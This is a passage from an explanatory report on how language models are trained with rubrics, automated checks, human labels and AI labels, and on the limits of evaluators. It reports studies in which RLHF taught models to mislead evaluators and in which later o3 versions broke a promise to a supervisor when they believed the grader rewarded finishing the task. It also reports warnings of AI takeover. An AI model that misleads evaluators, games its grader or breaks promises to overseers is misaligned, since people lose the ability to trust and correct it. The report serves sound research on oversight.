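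where $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ to request $x$ meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Criteria that describe mistakes have negative points.

Suppose a lawyer asks for a review of a contract that has no limit on liability. An answer earns five points for pointing out the missing limit, three for citing the relevant clause and two for explaining the risk in plain language, and loses five for inventing a law. An answer that points out the problem and explains it plainly but cites nothing gets 7 of the 10 possible points, a reward of 0.7. If it also invents a law, the reward falls to 0.2.

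An expert writes a rubric before the policy has written anything, and the developer can reuse it to grade every new answer to the same request. If a lawyer spends three hours on a rubric at $400 an hour and the policy writes 1,000 answers, the lawyer's time costs $1.20 per answer. If the lawyer instead read each answer for half an hour, it would cost $200 per answer. This comparison overstates the saving because 1,000 answers to one request teach the policy less than answers to 1,000 different requests. A varied training set needs many rubrics, which is why Mercor and similar companies hire so many professionals.

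An expert who writes a rubric has to predict what might go wrong. If the rubric omits a serious error, an answer can contain that error and still earn full marks. The judging model can also misapply a vague criterion, and a policy may learn to score well without doing the task well. Annotators who compare finished answers can notice problems that nobody expected, so occasional human comparisons are still useful for finding gaps in a rubric.

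### Checking the result automatically

Verifiable rewards replace a judge's opinion with an automatic check. The policy writes a program or solves a problem, and software runs tests or compares the result with a known answer. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

Training often compares several answers to the same prompt. In the method that Hou and colleagues used, each answer's reward becomes

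$$\tilde r_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that prompt. If one of four answers is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58, so training makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four are wrong, they have the same reward and the policy has no reason to prefer any of them. Developers therefore need problems that the policy can sometimes solve, but not always.

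People choose the problems, reference answers and tests. After that, each check takes only computing time. Srivastava and Aggarwal point out that rewards from these checks can improve a whole solution, whereas imitation only teaches a model to predict the next word.

Lambert describes a way to turn automatic checks into preference labels. A developer asks a model for a description of the ocean, once with an instruction to write only in lower case and once without it. Software confirms which answer follows the instruction and labels it as preferred, so the label is free. Lambert reports that such pairs can work better than general judgements of quality in narrow areas. They train the policy to follow the instruction but not to write a good description.

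Software can check only part of the result of many useful tasks. It can check that a report has five sections and that its totals add up, but not whether it identifies the most important finding. If the reward covers only the checkable parts, the policy isn't rewarded for improving the rest. Developers can combine automatic checks with rubrics or human comparisons, but then they have to decide how much weight to give each.

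### Human and AI feedback compared

In the best-known early comparison, *RLAIF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained one policy to summarise Reddit posts using human labels and another using a language model's labels. When shown these summaries alongside those of an imitation-trained model, people preferred the AI-feedback summaries 71% of the time and the human-feedback summaries 73% of the time. On a separate test, people judged 88% of the answers from a policy trained with AI feedback harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback.

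The researchers estimated the cost at about $0.06 for an AI label and $0.67 for a human one. People judged the finished policies, so the evaluation didn't rely on the model that had supplied the training labels. The test is good evidence that AI labels were an adequate and much cheaper substitute for ordinary annotators on short, familiar tasks, but it doesn't show that they can replace a specialist. The prices are from 2023, and judging a long legal document would cost more, whether a person or a model did it.

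In Liu and colleagues' 2025 experiments, human labels improved a reward model more than labels from models did. The researchers started with a reward model trained on a small dataset, added pairs that people or models had checked, and measured the change in its average score on tests of reward models. The score rose by 2.3 points with pairs that people had checked, compared with 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, with pairs that only models had checked.

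A second experiment varied the help that the human annotators received:

| What annotators had | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and criteria for judging it | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a detailed procedure | +3.2 |

Without help, people barely did better than the models had in the first experiment. Most of the improvement came from requiring annotators to check their judgements, using a search engine for factual questions and an AI assistant to run code. Liu and colleagues call the labels human because annotators made the final choice, but models contributed a lot to them.

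The annotators labeled different sets of pairs in each condition. Reward models trained on those sets before the experiment differed by up to 0.6 points, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain. The full procedure's 2.1-point advantage over the middle condition is too large for the difference between sets to explain. The full procedure also takes more time, so its better labels were almost certainly more expensive.

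These results don't show that people are inherently better judges, because the annotators could look things up and the models couldn't. The models' labels might also have improved with that ability. Liu and colleagues also suggest that their judging models may have been too weak. Such models were improving quickly at the time. On JudgeBench, a test of choosing between two answers to difficult questions, GPT-4o scored 59.8%, while o3-mini, a later model that reasons before it answers, scored 86.2% at its highest setting. Current models are much stronger than either, so the 2.2-point gap between human and AI checking may no longer hold.

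The two studies also measured different things. Lee, Phatale and colleagues asked people to judge finished policies, while Liu and colleagues tested reward models. A reward model with a higher score doesn't always lead to a better policy. On RewardBench, an older test of reward models, gains above a score of about 80 often brought no improvement on other tests.

The comparisons suggest that AI feedback is good value where the better answer is easy to recognise. Human labels are worth paying for when annotators have the time, knowledge and tools to find something a judging model would miss.

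### Sending some comparisons to people

Developers don't have to choose one source for every label. Liu and colleagues built their dataset by combining a small number of human labels with a much larger number of AI labels. They repeated these steps eight times:

1. People carefully label a small set of pairs, which the researchers use to test the reward model.
2. The reward model trains on labels from AI judges, and the researchers see which of the human-labelled pairs it gets wrong.
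3. The system searches a large pool for similar pairs, taking more of them where the reward model did badly.
4. AI judges label the new pairs, after reading similar examples with human labels.

The number of similar pairs depends on $p$, the probability that the reward model gave to the answer people preferred. If $p$ is 0.5 or less, the system takes eight. Otherwise it takes $8(1-p)$, rounded up, so a pair with $p = 0.6$ leads to four new pairs and one with $p = 0.9$ leads to one. The AI judges therefore mostly label the kinds of comparison that are difficult for the reward model.

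Showing the judges similar human-labelled examples improved the reward model by about 0.9 points compared with AI labels alone. The improvement was larger when people checked the pairs themselves, but with examples, each human label could guide many AI labels. The eight rounds produced about one million pairs.

The researchers then processed tens of millions more pairs without any human work. They kept a pair if its label matched their best reward model's prediction, and used AI judges to evaluate many of the others. As a second check, they used a separate reward model trained only on labels that people had verified. Altogether, 26 million of the 40 million pairs passed. Reversing the labels on many of the rejected pairs and adding them back improved the results further, so many of the original labels were probably wrong.

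This approach uses human time efficiently, but if a reward model and the AI judges make the same mistake, they agree and no person checks the pair. The human-labelled set can reveal the mistake only if it contains similar cases. A developer could guard against this by sending people a random sample of the pairs on which all the models agree, as well as the difficult ones.

### Biases in AI judges

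AI judges can pick up human biases from their training data. A model that learned from annotators who liked long or flattering answers may favour such answers when it labels new data.

Careful data can reduce some of these biases. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model picks the better answer even when the worse one has a more attractive style. An earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly in 80.0% of cases when the two answers had the same style and in 54.0% when the worse one looked better. The best standard version of Liu and colleagues' reward model scored 95.0% and 86.5%. Its accuracy still fell when the worse answer looked better, but by 8.5 percentage points rather than 26.

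AI judges may also show *self-preference*, scoring their own writing higher than equally good writing by people or other models. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found this when GPT-4 and other models judged summaries of news articles. The researchers also trained models to recognise their own writing, and the better a model became at this, the more it favoured itself. These models are now old and the test covered only summaries, so the bias may be stronger or weaker when current models judge longer work.

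A small self-preference can reverse a label. Suppose a human report deserves a score 0.5 higher than a model's report, but the judge adds 1.0 to the model's report because it resembles the judge's own writing. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model's report wins 62% of comparisons when it should win only 38%. A reward model trained on these labels learns to score the worse report higher.

In ordinary training, the policy writes both answers in a pair. If the judge's bias towards its own style raises both scores equally, the label doesn't change. The bias matters when one answer is closer to that style, because training then pushes the policy towards it. It also matters when developers compare a model's work with a person's, for example to decide whether the model can take over a task.

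A developer can test for self-preference by asking experts to compare human and AI work, then giving the judge the same pairs. At $200 a label, 200 comparisons would cost $40,000, or 1% of the price of 20,000 expert labels. If the judge agreed with the experts 80% of the time, the margin of error would be about five or six percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a serious bias if the experts can tell which work is better.

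## Feedback on work that people cannot easily check

When experts compare two pieces of work, their labels are only useful if they can tell which one is better. Annotators may lack the time, expertise or facts to tell good work from work that only looks good, and training then rewards work for looking good. Help from AI models made people more accurate in several experiments. But in two studies of specialist questions, people who checked a model's answers did no better than if they had accepted every answer, and in another experiment one-sided advice made some people less accurate.

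### When judging is easier than doing

The case for human feedback relies heavily on the idea that people can judge work they could not produce. Whether they can do this depends on what they have to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,633 takes a while, but anyone who sees the answer, 89 and 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. No such pair exists for 8,629, and someone checking this by hand has to try every prime up to 89, which is as much work as finding the answer.

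Similarly, an annotator can confirm a bug in a program by running the input that triggers it, but to confirm that a long program has no bugs, she has to examine all of it. Many labels require this kind of search, because preferring one answer to another often means judging that it contains no serious mistake. The backflip was easy to judge because a short clip showed everything that mattered.

If an annotator can't judge the work, the remedy depends on the reason. If she lacks time, the developer can pay for more of it. If she lacks expertise, more time may not help, and the developer needs a specialist, if one exists. If she lacks access to the facts, neither remedy works. Suppose an agent reports that it ran 50 tests on a program and that all of them passed. An annotator who sees only this report can't tell whether the agent ran the tests, even if she has plenty of time and expertise, so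 she needs the log of what the agent did.

A capable agent can cause all three problems at once, for example by producing thousands of lines of specialised code and a short summary of how it tested them.

### Evaluators before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could evaluate two small language models before and after training. In the first task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 3,700 words and argued for its answer. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests.

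The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, and they earned more for correct judgements. The researchers could check those judgements because several people without a time limit had already determined the correct answers to the reading questions, and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human labels to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' judgements (0.59) almost as strongly as those judgements correlated with each other (0.63).

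| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, although the share of correct answers barely changed. With the first reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance. They don't seem to have become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards (558 seconds compared with 540).

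The time limit was already a serious problem before RLHF. A passage of this length takes about 15 minutes to read, and evaluators who had only three minutes were wrong more than 40% of the time.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll discovered a major flaw in the training while trying to build on the study, and they describe it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the policy received only about the first tenth of a typical passage. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as not containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check whether the answer was right.

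Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. RLHF then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the passages.

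According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had left the information out on purpose, because real annotators often can't check long texts. Many annotators can't, but the evaluators in this study had the passage, so the reward model was given less information than the people whose judgement it was supposed to predict.

The replication covered only one of the three settings. It did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluation, but it found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. The original measurements still show that people can get worse at spotting errors after a policy trains against a grader that can't check its work, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens when the grader has the relevant facts. In a separate test by Wen and colleagues, models trained on actual correctness became more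 accurate and misled evaluators far less often.

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead people. They point out that this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings, as the GPT-4o update suggests. They also argue that users' ratings differ from hired annotators' labels.

### Learning what the grader rewards

A policy may also learn to satisfy its *grader*, meaning whatever scores its work, instead of doing what the developer intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking policy behaves just like one that follows the developer's intentions, so developers can't distinguish the two with an ordinary test.

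The researchers separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader $G$ preferred some feature $f$ and another authority $D$, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. A second copy trained on documents with these preferences reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

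$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term is the rate at which the first copy's behaviour shows feature $f$, and the second term is the same rate for the second copy. A positive gap means that the model agrees with the grader.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then needed that tool to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When the preferences were reversed, it broke the promise 9% of the time, a gap of 78 points. The rates for an early version were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points.

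The gap also grew on neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Models in later stages sided more with the grader against users or developers, while their preferences between the other authorities changed much less. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that this trend was strong on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. The researchers also tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it usually identified that authority.

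This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader than to the people it is meant to serve. A more accurate grader would reduce the conflict between satisfying the grader and serving those people, but it would not show how the model behaves when it believes nobody is grading. The late version's 9% rate depended on the model's belief about what earned reward, so it may not reflect honesty.

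The experiment does not show whether models treat human annotators the same way. The grader in the invented documents was an automatic program for scoring code, and most of the tests involved coding. In a test about falsifying regulatory reports, the late version's honesty also depended on its beliefs about the grader, but that grader was automatic too. Annotators disagree with each other and change their minds, so their preferences may be harder for a policy to learn. But Højmark and colleagues also suggest that a chatbot trained with RLHF may be most aware of what earns reward in conversations. Researchers could test this with the same method, using documents in which annotators prefer confident answers and users prefer cautious ones.

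At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 study that scaled up human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), the concern is that training gives AI systems an incentive to score well instead of teaching them to help people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

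By a takeover, Christiano means that AI systems pursuing their own goals make the important decisions and people can't stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate for the coming year. These estimates are one expert's judgement, and the experiments on graders can't confirm or refute them. His concern carries some weight as a criticism of human feedback because he helped to develop the method.

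### Helping the evaluator

The main response to these problems is to help evaluators, often with other AI models. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested several kinds of help on questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. For the first study, they chose questions they expected non-specialists to find hard. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19.

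| Help that people received | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a model that was right 75% of the time | 55% | 71% |
| Arguments for both answers, in addition to the conversation | 69% | 73% |
| Suggested research questions, in addition to the model's answer and web searches | 74% | 73% |
| Debate about COVID-19 claims | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One AI adviser on COVID-19 claims (people with mainstream views) | 63.4% | 55.9% |

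The 192 participants in the first row scored 71% after about seven minutes on each question, less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer the model gave. Some of them knew they could earn a bonus for questioning the model well, but the bonus made no detectable difference.

Suppose a model is right with probability $q$. An evaluator wrongly rejects a share $o$ of its right answers and corrects a share $c$ of its wrong ones, so her accuracy is

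$$q(1-o) + (1-q)c$$

This is higher than $q$ only if $c/o$ is greater than $q/(1-q)$. If the model is right 75% of the time, she must correct wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which she rejects right ones. If it is right 95% of the time, the ratio must be more than 19.

In this study, each participant saw one question that the model had originally got wrong, and 72 of the 192 (37.5%) ended up with the right answer. Given their overall accuracy, they must have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers, so they were only about twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one. They also deserve only part of the credit for the 72 corrections, because in 20 of them the model itself supported the right answer during the conversation.

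However, accuracy alone doesn't fully measure how useful feedback is for training. An evaluator who accepts every answer scores 75% but provides no training signal. These participants ultimately agreed with the model in about 82% of cases where it was right and 63% of cases where it was wrong, so their labels contained some information, but not much for the time they spent.

In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They read the model's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question searching the web. Half also received research questions the model had written to help people check its answer. When the answer was wrong, subject experts thought at least one of these questions was likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction. The two groups still scored 73% and 74%, and people in both became more confident in the model's answers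 after researching them, even when those answers were wrong. The basic pay was $17.50 per question, which is expensive for a check that is no more accurate than accepting the model's answer.

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people and a model together outperformed either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that part of this success probably came from people answering the questions they already knew the answers to and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy helps less as models learn more of what people know.

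They also cite a review of 106 experiments, in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The teams tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI at the task, but evaluators of very capable systems face the opposite situation.

### Debate and one-sided advice

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Proponents hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one, and that each side will point out what the other gets wrong or leaves out. With a single adviser, the person has to find these weaknesses alone.

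The COVID-19 experiment supports this reasoning. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for people sceptical of the scientific consensus. The single adviser lowered the accuracy of people with mainstream views by 7.5 points, and so persuaded some of them to give up correct beliefs.

One-sided advice may do less harm in ordinary use than in experiments. Researchers usually tell the adviser to argue for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a good model would choose the right answer more often. But in an earlier study that Recchia and colleagues describe, judges agreed with advisers more often as the advisers became stronger, and the judges became less accurate because the advisers often argued for the wrong answer.

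Recchia and colleagues' own test of opposing arguments had mixed results. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. People who read both arguments did better on the questions the model had got wrong, where evaluators are most needed. This comparison was not planned in advance, but it suggests that opposing arguments make people less likely to defer to a wrong answer.

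Testing debate with human judges is slow, so researchers often use weaker AI models as judges instead. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared single advisers, two forms of debate and group discussions, including groups in which one person deliberated with two language models. It found that debate led people to correct their judgments but did not have this effect on weaker AI models. A failure with AI judges therefore doesn't show that debate would fail with people.

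Debate can't fully replace access to the facts. If the two sides disagree about what a log contains, the judge still has to see the log or check its contents some other way.

### Critiques and smaller questions

A critique can make checking much easier. Instead of searching a whole program for bugs, an annotator can check whether one bug flagged by another model is real. If that model finds nothing, she still doesn't know whether the program is free of bugs or the model missed some.

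Bad critiques also take time to read. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), people rated critiques and found that those written by models were disproportionately weak. Each rating took about 5 to 15 minutes, even when the argument and the critique were both short. At that speed, rating four critiques of one answer would take 20 minutes to an hour and cost about $17 to $50 at the median advertised rate for AI training work. A simple verdict would probably take less time than the dataset's detailed rating form.

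The dataset does not test whether reading critiques makes annotators more accurate. In 2024, Wen and colleagues noted that most research on critiques, debate and similar aids had not tested them on errors that mislead people. This gap is serious because aids that help people catch obvious mistakes may be useless against those that RLHF tends to leave behind.

Developers can also split the work into questions that people can check separately. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested this on default judgments, which a judge can issue when someone fails to respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers of debt cases checked seven requirements, including the debtor's address and the date of the last payment, with and without an AI assistant. They made no more false findings with the assistant than without it on any requirement, and on six of the seven they found at least as many of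 the items they were looking for.

Reviewers sometimes relied on the assistant too much, but they caught most of its mistakes, and the two together were more accurate than the assistant alone. This result is better than those in Recchia and colleagues' studies, probably because a reviewer can compare a suggested address with the documents in seconds, without knowing much law. The researchers recommend looking for tasks like this, where checking an answer is faster than producing one.

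Splitting the work helps less when a decision needs every part to be right. If a reviewer judges each of seven requirements correctly 95% of the time and her mistakes are independent, she gets all seven right in only about 70% of cases. Some errors in the work also involve more than one part. Two clauses of a contract can each be sensible but contradict each other, and a reviewer who checks them separately won't notice.
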